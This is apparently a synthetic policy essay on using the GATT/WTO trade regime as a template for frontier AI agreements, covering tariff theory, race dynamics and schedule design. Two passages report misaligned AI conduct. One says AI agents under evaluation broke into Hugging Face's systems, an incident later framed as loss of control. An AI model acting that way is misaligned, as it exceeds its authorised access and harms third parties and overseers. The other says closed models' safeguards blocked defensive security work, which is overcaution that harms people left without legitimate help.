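# The GATT and WTO as a template for international agreements on frontier AI

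## The trade regime and the proposals for frontier AI

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a treaty under which governments limit the tariffs (taxes on imports) and other barriers they place on one another's goods. Twenty-three governments negotiated it in 1947. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered it alongside newer agreements on services and intellectual property. Over several decades the members lowered their tariffs through repeated bargaining, even though they didn't trust each other very much.

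That record interests people who work on AI governance. Some of them want governments to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems, and such limits would probably have to start small, tighten over time and hold between rivals. Whether the trade regime could be a model for these limits depends on how each part of it works. It also depends on how much the regime relies on having a physical good that officials can count at a border, which AI may lack.

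### From GATT to the WTO

GATT began as a stopgap while the governments that negotiated it planned an International Trade Organization. They wanted their tariff cuts to take effect before the organization's charter was ready, so they applied GATT provisionally from January 1948. The US Congress never approved the charter, the organization never came into being, and the provisional treaty governed most of the world's trade for 47 years. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, describes GATT's purpose as economic growth through lower trade barriers, with limits on discriminatory tariffs and a peaceful way to resolve disputes.

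Members negotiated in long sessions called rounds. The eighth, the Uruguay Round, ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO. The new organisation kept the GATT text, added agreements on services and intellectual property, and gave members a much stronger procedure for settling disputes.

Suppose a country charges a 20% tariff on imported bicycles and promises, in a negotiation, never to charge more than 10%. The promise is called a concession, and the 10% ceiling is called a binding. The country may then charge 4%, but not 12%. It enters the ceiling in its schedule, the list of its commitments, which forms an enforceable annex to the treaty. It made the promise because a trading partner offered something of roughly equal value, perhaps a lower tariff on wheat. This kind of exchange is called reciprocity. Under most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, the country must then give every member the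 best bicycle tariff it gives anyone, including members that offered nothing in return.

A country that wants to join later negotiates its own terms with the existing members, a process called accession. Members that want to go further than the rest can make a plurilateral agreement among themselves. Sometimes they add a critical mass rule, under which the agreement takes effect only when its parties account for a stated share of the activity, such as 90% of trade.

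If the country in the example raises its bicycle tariff to 15%, an exporting member can bring a complaint before a panel. If the country loses and still refuses to comply, the WTO can authorise the injured member to suspend concessions, which means withdrawing trade benefits equal to its loss. The most sensitive of the treaty's exceptions is the security exception, which lets a state set aside its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. The rules also cover some behind-the-border measures, meaning domestic policies such as subsidies or safety rules that customs officers cannot observe. An AI agreement would mostly regulate behind-the-border measures.

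### What an AI agreement would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes enormous amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators favour this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and because reaching that much compute takes thousands of specialised chips.

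Model release means making a model available outside its developer. A developer can offer a controlled service, keeping the weights on its own servers while customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can then monitor use and cut a customer off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Tariffs offer no close parallel, because a government can reverse a tariff cut, though with consequences, but can do very little once weights are published.

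Publishing weights still has serious defenders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models in its defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An agreement that restricted the release of weights would have to address cases like this one.

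Proposals for international agreements on frontier AI take several overlapping forms. Some would set a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on training compute or on the computing capacity a state or developer may use. The strictest drafts are intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others would have an international body certify jurisdictions whose AI rules meet a common standard, and members would restrict trade in AI products or components with those that fail. Chip-access agreements would offer advanced chips to countries that accept safety obligations. Framework conventions begin with general principles and leave specific duties to later protocols. All of these need verification, a way for parties to check that others are complying.

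Only the last family has produced a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has opened for signature a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention addresses how AI systems affect people's rights and sets no ceiling on training compute.

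### Who has looked to the WTO, and for what

Research on AI governance often draws comparisons with existing institutions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by function, including building scientific consensus, enforcing standards or restrictions, and distributing benefits or access. The trade regime does not fit neatly into any one of these models, because its members negotiate rules, enforce them, and grant each other access to markets in return for accepting them.

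People who cite the WTO as a model for AI governance mostly want to copy its dispute settlement. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspections combined with technical help, the UN's climate panel for repeated scientific assessment, the World Health Organization for early warning, and the WTO for "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms". Its passage on trade mentions reciprocity and tariff concessions only in a footnote.

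Binding arbitration is an odd part of the trade regime to single out. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has been unable to function since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Greenspon had already noted the problem in 2020, yet the World Internet Conference report describes a system of binding arbitration that has made trade efficient and orderly. The negotiations, which account for much of the fall in tariffs, get far less attention.

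The same report warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". Its reasons are fairly general. AI systems can generate content, act autonomously, keep changing and spread across many sectors, so it is hard to define the boundaries of what to govern. The report later raises a more specific difficulty, which is that multilateral rule-making takes years while AI systems change by the month or even the week. That objection applies directly to GATT, whose negotiating rounds grew longer as membership grew.

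Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares the WTO with the IAEA, ICANN (which manages internet domain names) and the IEEE (an engineers' association that sets technical standards). The WTO is Bayer's example of treaty-based dispute settlement backed by economic leverage. Bayer finds that legitimacy, flexibility and enforceability often trade off against each other, and that bodies with real enforcement tools tend to become politicised and slow.

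Bayer therefore proposes enforcement through a new organisation, initiated by the EU, that would license the APIs through which customers reach high-risk models. A violator would lose its registration or its access keys. This is closer to a customs post than to dispute settlement, since it creates a single point where someone can check a permission before a service passes through. The proposal has large gaps, however. Bayer concedes that developers could use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run models in closed systems. Licensing APIs would also do little to control models with published weights, which can be run without an API.

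Greenspon's paper, written for the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, compares eleven arrangements, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the Outer Space Treaty, on the involvement of private actors, barriers to entry, the importance of national security and the ease of opting out. It rates GATT and the WTO low on ease of opting out and moderate on the importance of national security. Greenspon judges them similar to AI in their global scope and in the value of common rules, but different in the speed of technological change. The paper also treats GATT and the WTO as separate stages of the trade regime, with GATT favouring broad membership and the WTO favouring compliance.

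Greenspon calls these ratings suggestive, and some of the reasoning is out of date. It was fair to say in 2020 that AI had relatively low barriers to entry, but training a leading model now takes capital and chips that few companies can assemble. That makes an international agreement easier, since there are fewer parties to bring in and fewer sites to watch. The security rating would now be less favorable to an agreement, as the American chip controls show.

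*International AI Institutions* cautions that proposals that draw on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much the conditions for founding them have changed, a caution that applies to all three comparisons. States now tend to stretch existing norms or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### AI clauses in ordinary trade agreements

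A new AI agreement could copy GATT's form, including its schedules and reciprocal commitments. A separate approach is to add AI provisions to existing agreements that are mainly about commerce. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, argue for doing this one bilateral agreement at a time because they think a global AI treaty is improbable. They point out that even an agreement on electronic commerce stalled at the WTO, where a single member can block a plurilateral deal.

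AI clauses in trade agreements are still few and limited. The China–Mauritius agreement, signed in 2019, was one of the earliest to mention AI, and did so only in passing. The first stand-alone article on AI appeared in the 2020 digital economy agreement between Australia and Singapore. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 trade agreements with some provision for AI, and they cite a WTO estimate that 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision as of October 2025.

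Most of the clauses are weakly worded, saying only that the parties "shall endeavour" to cooperate, exchange information or promote responsible use. A government that does none of these things breaks no enforceable promise, so a dispute panel has nothing to rule on. In GATT terms, such a clause contains no binding. Other provisions in the same agreements are stronger. Some require parties to permit cross-border data flows, and some forbid governments to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of market access. These provisions affect how companies build AI, but their purpose is to open markets, not to limit what anyone trains or releases.

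Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to set dates by which best-effort commitments become binding, with a standing committee to update definitions and conduct joint audits. They also want governments to give notice before imposing export controls on chips, except in urgent national security circumstances, and to grant partners non-discriminatory access to computing resources "to the extent possible". These qualifications suggest that even advocates of binding AI clauses expect governments to insist on exceptions for chips.

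### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The existing forums, some under the United Nations and some between the United States and China, are for discussion. No government is negotiating anything like a schedule of AI commitments.

The UN process has two parts, both stemming from a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which first met on 3 March 2026. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the conflict such panels face between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from it. In a preliminary report issued on 1 July, the panel stressed that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The second part is the Global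 Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open in Geneva a few days later. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed it as two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society.

In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face breach. According to the brief, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity for practices to adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It also found that the governance problem is moving from AI models to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. That shift poses a difficulty for any agreement that counts only training compute, because the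 same trained model can be more or less dangerous depending on the tools and access it has.

Two days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared international rules. According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. This approach is gradual, like those modeled on the trade regime, but it sets out no exchange of concessions. The day before the executives spoke, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

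In July China launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls. Any bargain over AI limits would have to address that complaint, and access to chips is the obvious thing to offer countries that accept the limits.

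Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved faster than the UN's, though they started from little. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI. In September China's commerce ministry announced that a first dialogue had taken place, although American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The two leaders then agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet both report these agreements and a next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

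Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most substantive commitment so far, but it is oral and has no published text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

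The United States and China are also bargaining over tariffs reciprocally. Through what they call the Board of Trade, each has proposed to cut duties on imports from the other, covering about $30 billion of non-strategic goods. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that this arrangement works partly because it excludes AI, advanced semiconductors and export controls. The two governments are therefore using reciprocity, but for farm products and consumer goods. The Shenzhen meeting produced no announcement on the tariff cuts, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) suggests that the leaders will probably decide on them at their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

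## The problems that trade agreements and AI agreements solve

Economists have long advised small countries to drop their tariffs whether or not other countries do. If that advice were right for every country, and governments followed it, they would have nothing to negotiate. *The WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger 2009) starts its review of the research from this puzzle. Governments may sign trade agreements to stop harming each other or to stop harming themselves, and these two explanations have different implications for AI.

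### How a tariff shifts costs abroad

The first answer rests on a country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. A country that buys a large share of a product can push down the price foreign sellers receive for it, for example by imposing a tariff.

As an invented example, suppose country A imports 60,000 bicycles a year from country B at $60 each, then imposes a tariff of $40 per bicycle. B's manufacturers can't pass on the whole tariff without losing too many sales, so the price in A rises to $80, the manufacturers receive $40, and imports fall to 40,000. A's government collects $1.6 million a year. Half of this comes from buyers in A, who pay $20 more per bicycle, and half from manufacturers in B, who receive $20 less. A gains the $0.8 million that comes from B's manufacturers but loses $0.2 million because its buyers purchase fewer bicycles,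 for a net gain of $0.6 million. B loses $1 million.

Now suppose B imports a different product from A on identical terms and can do the same thing. The table gives each country's yearly gains from trade, in millions of dollars.

| | B has no tariff | B has a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no tariff** | A 3.6, B 3.6 | A 2.6, B 4.2 |
| **A has a tariff** | A 4.2, B 2.6 | A 3.2, B 3.2 |

Whatever B does, A gains $0.6 million by having a tariff, and the same is true for B. Both therefore impose one, and each ends up with $3.2 million instead of the $3.6 million it would have had if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cuts its tariff alone loses $0.6 million, but both gain if they cut their tariffs together.

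For a government that cares only about national income, the best tariff rate is 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of foreign export supply. This is the percentage by which foreigners increase their exports when the price rises by 1%. In the example ε is 1, so the best rate is 100%, or $40 on a $40 bicycle. A small country faces an almost infinite ε, because sellers can easily go elsewhere, and its best tariff is zero. If A were small, a $40 tariff would leave the price foreign sellers receive at $60 and raise the price buyers in A pay to $100. Imports would fall to 20,000, and A would lose $0.8 million.

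Real governments also care about particular groups, such as steelworkers and farmers. *An Economic Theory of GATT* (Bagwell and Staiger 1999) therefore allows a government's objectives to include how income is distributed at home. In a later review, Bagwell and Staiger write these objectives as W(p, pʷ), where p is the domestic price and pʷ is the world price. A tariff changes both. The change in p matters to the government for domestic reasons, since it costs consumers money but may win political support. The change in pʷ moves money from foreigners to the country with the tariff.

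Bagwell and Staiger then imagine governments that ignore the second effect and choose tariffs only for domestic reasons. They prove that no further agreement could make one of these governments better off without making the other worse off. Each already has the domestic price it wants, so a small change in a tariff gains it almost nothing at home, and the change in the world price only moves money between the two countries. A trade agreement therefore only has to remove the part of the tariff that exists because foreigners bear some of the cost. It can leave each government to decide how much to protect its farmers.

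One objection is that trade negotiators talk about access to markets and almost never mention the terms of trade. Bagwell and Staiger reply that both describe the same event, because when A's tariff pushes down the price that B's manufacturers receive, it also reduces the number of bicycles they can sell in A. The history also fits the theory. *GATT-Think*, a summary of this research, traces GATT's origin to the high tariffs of the 1920s and 1930s and the disastrous economic performance that accompanied them.

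### Tying the government's own hands

The second answer applies even to a small country that can't affect world prices. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, in *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures*, consider a government that lobbies can influence. Investors expect it to protect steel, so they build too many steel mills. Once the mills exist, the steel lobby offers the government enough support to make up for the harm a tariff does from then on. But nobody compensates the government for the earlier harm of investment going into steel instead of something more productive. The government would be better off if it could promise in advance not to protect steel, and a treaty makes that promise harder to break.

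In a later paper, Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare combine this motive with the terms-of-trade motive. They predict deeper tariff cuts where capital can easily leave an industry. The owners of such capital know that newcomers would soon compete away the profits from protection, so they don't fight the agreement very hard. Bagwell and Staiger accept that there is some evidence for the commitment theory, but note that it has so far explained little of GATT's design.

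### Evidence that governments use their market power

Many economists doubted that governments set tariffs with world prices in mind. Broda, Limão and Weinstein (2008) tested this in *Optimal Tariffs and Market Power*, using tariffs that 15 countries, including China and Russia, had set before WTO rules constrained them. They estimated more than 12,000 export supply elasticities, one for each product in each country, and asked whether a country charged higher tariffs on the products where it had more power over the price.

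Tariffs were about 9 percentage points higher on products where the importer had medium or high market power than on products where it had little. In China the difference was 35 points. These differences are large, since the average tariff in the typical country was about 10%. In the seven countries with enough data to compare the two, market power influenced tariffs at least as much as lobbying did.

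But the 9-point figure depends on the method. A simple comparison of products gives a difference of only about 1.5 points. Broda and colleagues get the larger figure when they predict a country's market power in each product from other countries' data, to correct for measurement error and omitted influences on tariffs. Actual tariffs are also far below the 160% that the formula implies at the median estimate of 1/ε, which was 1.6. So there is good evidence that governments respond to market power, but they don't exploit it fully.

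Ludema and Mayda point out that the 15-country test covers only half of the theory, because it concerns countries outside the WTO. Broda and colleagues rely on the United States to test the other half, that agreements remove the effect of market power on tariffs. Where the United States had market power, its non-tariff barriers and its tariffs on some non-members were higher, but its tariffs set under WTO rules showed no such pattern. But *Cooperation in WTO's Tariff Waters* estimates that members still set more than three quarters of their tariffs non-cooperatively. The "water" is the gap between a country's binding and the lower tariff it actually charges, and the country can set its tariff freely within that gap. Similarly, a compute cap far above anyone's planned training runs would not constrain them.

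### The dispute over whether membership raised trade

If the agreements worked, members should trade more. *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose 2003) looked for this effect in almost all bilateral trade between 1948 and 1999. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their incomes and the distance between them, and added factors such as a shared language or colonial history. Trade rose after countries joined GATT or the WTO, but the rise disappeared once the model accounted for the other factors. The same method found that special tariff preferences for developing countries more than doubled trade, so it could detect a large effect. NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?* reports that Rose also found members' trade policies were no more open than non-members'.

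Some replies dispute who counts as a member. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz show in *Institutions in International Relations* that many countries had rights and obligations under GATT without formally belonging to it, so comparing members with non-members counts some participants as non-members. Other replies find that the effect was uneven. Subramanian and Wei estimated that membership raised trade by 65% for developed countries but had no effect on trade for developing countries that had joined under GATT.

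The most important reply is that comparing a country's trade with members to its trade with non-members misses much of the change that joining brings. A country that joins the WTO usually lowers its tariffs for everyone, including non-members, and it may also publish clearer rules that help every exporter, so its trade with both groups rises. *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by also counting what each country sells at home. It finds that joining raised trade between members by 140% and trade between members and non-members by 72%. An earlier version, *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019), found that the effect became slightly negative when it left out domestic sales.

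*Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?* (Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero, 2019) agrees with Rose. It finds no effect across more than 200 countries and territories from 1948 to 2013, except when trade is measured in shares, which gives small countries more weight. But it lacks data on domestic sales, so it doesn't answer the reply from Larch and colleagues, who have the better argument here. The 140% figure still needs some caution, because the data behind it begin in 1980, after the early GATT rounds, and two of the four authors work at the WTO.

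Trade volumes also don't measure everything a binding does. China's entry into the WTO in 2001 changed few American tariffs, but it ended Congress's yearly vote on whether China would keep its low rates. Larch and colleagues cite an estimate that this certainty alone explains 22% of the later growth in Chinese exports to the United States. They also cite a model by Ossa in which preventing trade wars is worth up to $340 billion a year. Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues (2020) find that countries can gain from joining even if their trade doesn't grow, because their terms of trade improve.

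Anyone who evaluates an AI agreement could face a worse form of Rose's problem. If restraint by members makes AI safer for the whole world, comparing members with outsiders will show no benefit at all.

### An AI race under two sets of beliefs

In *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, Staiger (2021) uses the terms-of-trade theory to judge whether GATT's design can deal with new problems. The same approach works for AI. It starts by describing what each state would do without an agreement, then identifies what an agreement would have to change.

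Imagine two AI powers that can each race or restrain themselves. Give mutual restraint a value of 0. A state that races alone wins, which is worth 20, and the loser suffers a loss of 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of −10. These numbers are also invented. They represent the belief that losing is the worst thing that can happen. An essay published by Lawfare describes what lies behind this belief: coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI has given it unassailable military dominance. (Its authors think the race is misguided all the same.)

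| Losing is the worst outcome | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −40, B 20 |
| **A races** | A 20, B −40 | A −10, B −10 |

The race to build frontier AI has the same structure as the tariff war. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back.

Other people worry more about a catastrophe that would hit both sides, such as humans losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that models may soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them, and that the United States and China should help give safety work time to catch up. To represent this belief, suppose each state would lose 240 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of one is 10% if a single state races and 20% if both do, because competition makes them take less care.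 A state that races alone now gets 90% of 20, minus 10% of 240, or −6.

| Catastrophe is the worst outcome | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −60, B −6 |
| **A races** | A −6, B −60 | A −56, B −56 |

Here neither state wants to race if the other holds back. But each still prefers to race if the other is racing, since −56 is slightly better than −60. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. Verification could provide that confidence, and the agreement would need much lighter penalties than under the first set of beliefs.

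Both governments could agree that catastrophe is the worst outcome and still race. If its harm were set at 100, catastrophe would still be far worse than losing, but each state would race whatever the other did. Once the harm passed 180, a state would hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would too. At 200, it would need to be more than 80% confident. Above 280, it would hold back even if its rival raced, and no agreement would be necessary. The probabilities matter just as much, and nobody can measure them well.

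The two governments may also disagree. If A most fears losing the race and B most fears catastrophe, A will race and B will race in response. Avoiding a race therefore depends largely on whether both governments come to fear catastrophe most, and at about the same time. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes one way this shift could happen in the United States, in which the danger becomes much more obvious and politically important, and mainstream politicians become willing to discuss a treaty with China.

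### What a state gains by acting alone

The tariff and AI tables look alike under the first set of beliefs, but the policies behind them differ in an important way. Opening to trade usually benefits the country that opens, because its people get cheaper goods. For a small country, this benefit makes opening worthwhile even if no other country reciprocates. Broda and colleagues weaken this point somewhat by finding that even small countries have some market power. Still, a country that opens alone recovers part of its cost at home, and in the bicycle example its worst outcome is a smaller gain from trade, $2.6 million, than it could have had.

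AI restraint mostly works the other way round, because the state that holds back loses out while everyone becomes safer. In the second AI table, if both states are racing and A stops, A ends up 4 worse off and B ends up 50 better off. Most of B's gain comes from winning a race that has also become safer. This is an extreme case of free riding, since B benefits while giving up nothing. And if B's lead proved permanent, A couldn't reverse its mistake later, whereas a government can reverse a tariff cut.

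How much a state loses by holding back depends on how far ahead it is. *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If the American lead is large enough, the United States could slow down by itself. This is a fair point, but the United States could do so only while its lead lasts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as very inventive even with far less computing power.

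### Restraint that pays for itself

The tables also leave out the domestic effects of restraint, though some of the harm from AI falls at home. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another US-based company. A government that requires testing or incident reports protects its own citizens and firms first, and may lose little by it. Carnegie finds that China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. Some rules, such as limits on publishing model weights, may even help a state in the race because they can slow foreign developers more than domestic ones.

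The domestic benefits of restraint would have to be large to end the race by themselves. In the first AI table, a benefit of 10 to any state that restrains itself changes neither state's choice. Above 20, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and above 30, it holds back whatever the other does. The benefits of testing and registration might be large enough, because these measures are a small burden. The benefits of a cap on training compute for the most capable models are much less likely to be, because states fear falling behind.

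This suggests a division of labour similar to the one in Bagwell and Staiger's theory. Governments have their own reasons to deal with harms within their borders, such as fraud or unsafe products, so an agreement can leave those harms to them. It should concentrate on the risks that one state's developers impose on people in other states.

The commitment theory adds an exception. A government may want strict rules today but expect its AI companies to lobby against those rules after spending heavily on data centres. A promise to other countries could help it resist that lobbying. Companies might also fight such a promise less than expected, because they can use the same chips to run existing models for customers. A cap on new training runs would reduce a data centre's value without making it worthless, unless that value depended mainly on training ever larger models.

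## Schedules and units of measurement

Any agreement to restrain AI would have to state each government's promises precisely enough for the others to tell when it had broken them. Trade negotiators started with tariffs, which were easy to write down because a tariff is already a number. They found it much harder to write down limits on farm subsidies and rules for service industries, and AI negotiators would face problems more like those.

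### One line of a tariff schedule

Timor-Leste joined the WTO in 2024, and the WTO's *Schedule CLXXVIII* (2024) lists what it promised. The line for honey contains this information:

| Tariff number | Description | Bound rate | Other duties and charges | Initial negotiating right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0409.00.00 | Natural honey | 40% | 0 | Canada |

The tariff number comes from the Harmonized System, the World Customs Organization's classification of goods. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and countries can add more digits to make finer distinctions. The zero beside the bound rate means that Timor-Leste cannot get around that ceiling by adding a separate import surcharge. The last column shows that Canada negotiated this concession, which gives Canada a special claim to compensation if Timor-Leste wants to withdraw it.

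Customs officers calculate the duty on a shipment by multiplying its customs value by the tariff rate, according to METI, the Japanese trade ministry. If Timor-Leste applies a 5% rate to $10,000 worth of honey, the importer pays $500. Timor-Leste could raise the rate to 40% and collect $4,000 without breaking its promise, but a rate of 41% would break it. It could also cheat by overstating the honey's value. If officials valued the same honey at $20,000, a 40% duty would be $8,000, or 80% of the real price. WTO rules therefore generally base the customs value on the price the importer actually paid.

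The schedule doesn't show the 5% applied rate, which appears in the country's own customs tariff. Applied rates can be much lower than bound ones. The WTO's handbook on reading schedules gives the example of Brazil, which once had unbound duties of 70% on retreaded tyres and 85% on the rubber strips for retreading them. In the Uruguay Round it bound both at 35%, and by 2006 it was charging 14% and 16%. It made no commitment on the main category of vehicle tyres. Unbound products have become rare in developed countries. The Jean Monnet Program (2025) notes that the Uruguay Round raised the share of product lines these countries had bound from 78% to 99%.

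The product descriptions matter as much as the tariff rates. Timor-Leste may charge up to 50% on a fighting cock that weighs 2 kilograms or less, but only 10% on a heavier one. This rule is easy to apply because anyone can weigh a bird and the kilogram doesn't change. But the product codes sometimes change, and members then have to rewrite their schedules to match. Any member can object before the new version becomes binding, so the process is slow even when the changes are only technical.

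### An index for farm support

Governments also help their farmers through behind-the-border measures such as guaranteed prices and cheap fertiliser. A panel of experts under the economist Gottfried Haberler raised this with GATT's members in 1958. In the 1970s the economist Tim Josling worked out how to combine different kinds of farm support into one figure. The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture turned a version of his measure into law as the Aggregate Measurement of Support (AMS). Developed countries agreed to cut their total AMS by 20% over six years, starting in 1995.

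The largest part of the index is usually market price support, which the agreement defines as follows:

Market price support = (official price − reference price) × eligible production

The official price is the one the government guarantees to farmers. The reference price is fixed, and for the WTO's founding members the legal text sets it at the average price at the border in 1986–88. Eligible production is the quantity that qualifies for the official price. The government then adds any subsidies that aren't exempt and subtracts special levies that farmers pay.

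Suppose a developed country guarantees its farmers $250 a tonne for wheat, the reference price is $150, and the whole harvest of 10 million tonnes is eligible. Market price support is the $100 difference multiplied by 10 million tonnes, or $1,000 million. The government also spends $200 million on fertiliser subsidies for wheat and collects $50 million in levies, so the AMS for wheat is $1,150 million. A developed country can leave a product out of its total if the AMS is no more than 5% of the value of production, here $125 million. The AMS for wheat is far above that, so all of it counts. If the country's other products add $300 million, its total is $1,450 million. If its total in the base period was $2,000 million, the 20% cut lowers its ceiling to $1,600 million, and the country complies.

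Now suppose the government abolishes the guaranteed price but keeps a high tariff on imported wheat. The tariff can hold the domestic price at $250, so farmers are no worse off. But the index falls by $1,000 million, because its formula uses the official price, which no longer exists, instead of the domestic market price.

Negotiators knew that a fixed reference price was poor economics. Brink and Orden (2020), in *Taking Stock and Looking Forward on Domestic Support under the WTO Agreement*, explain that some governments, especially the European Communities, didn't want a legally binding ceiling on a figure that moved with world prices, which they couldn't control. So the formula uses only things that governments set themselves. As world prices move away from the reference price, the result becomes a less accurate measure of the support farmers get. If the world price of wheat has since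 risen to $240, the guaranteed price in the example gives farmers only $10 a tonne more than they would get anyway, or $100 million in all, but the index is still $1,000 million.

Both kinds of error have occurred in practice. The United States complained that China had exceeded its limits on grain support in 2012–15, and the case depended largely on the inputs to the formula. The panel took its reference price from 1996–98 rather than 1986–88, and counted all production in the regions where China ran the programme rather than the smaller amount that the government bought (Ahn and Orden 2021). On that basis, China had exceeded its limits for wheat and two kinds of rice in all four years. But Brink and Orden calculate that China could comply with the ruling while hardly reducing its real support. For India, some calculations under the same rules show far more support than its farmers actually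 receive.

Exemptions weaken the index further. There is no limit on support that meets the criteria of the "green box", a category for policies with little effect on trade. Developing countries can also exempt some subsidies for inputs such as fertiliser and water. Brink and Orden cite research showing that when farmers can use as much of a subsidised input as they like, the subsidy distorts trade about 1.3 times as much as the same amount of price support. But they also find that support has shifted towards less harmful kinds since 1995, so the exemptions have probably done some good.

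The choice of base years gave governments another way to soften their commitments. The agreement also made them replace import quotas with tariffs, which they could set from the gap between domestic and foreign prices in 1986–88, when it was unusually wide. According to Yamashita, people at the time called this "dirty tariffication". Japan's rice tariff, 341 yen per kilogram, is high enough to keep out almost all imports beyond a quota. The United States was able to meet its AMS commitments through 2000 without further changes to its farm programmes, partly because its support had been so high in the base period.

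All of this relies on governments reporting their own figures, and they report late. Brink and Orden's survey appeared in April 2020 and covers reports for the years up to 2016. Godo, writing on Japan's rice policy, had official figures only up to 2009 and had to estimate the next two years.

Members have been unable to repair the index. A bad unit of measurement can evidently last for decades once countries have built their commitments on it. Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), a running timeline of the farm talks, records that in March 2026 a third ministerial conference in a row ended with no outcome on agriculture. By October, delegates were taking lessons in the history of the talks because so few of them remembered it.

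### Services and the use of lists

Negotiators wrote the schedules of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) mostly in words and didn't try to build an index for services. Each member lists the sectors it is willing to open and, for each sector, writes an entry for each of four modes of supply. A supplier can serve foreign customers from home (for example, online), serve customers who travel to it, open a branch abroad, or send staff abroad.

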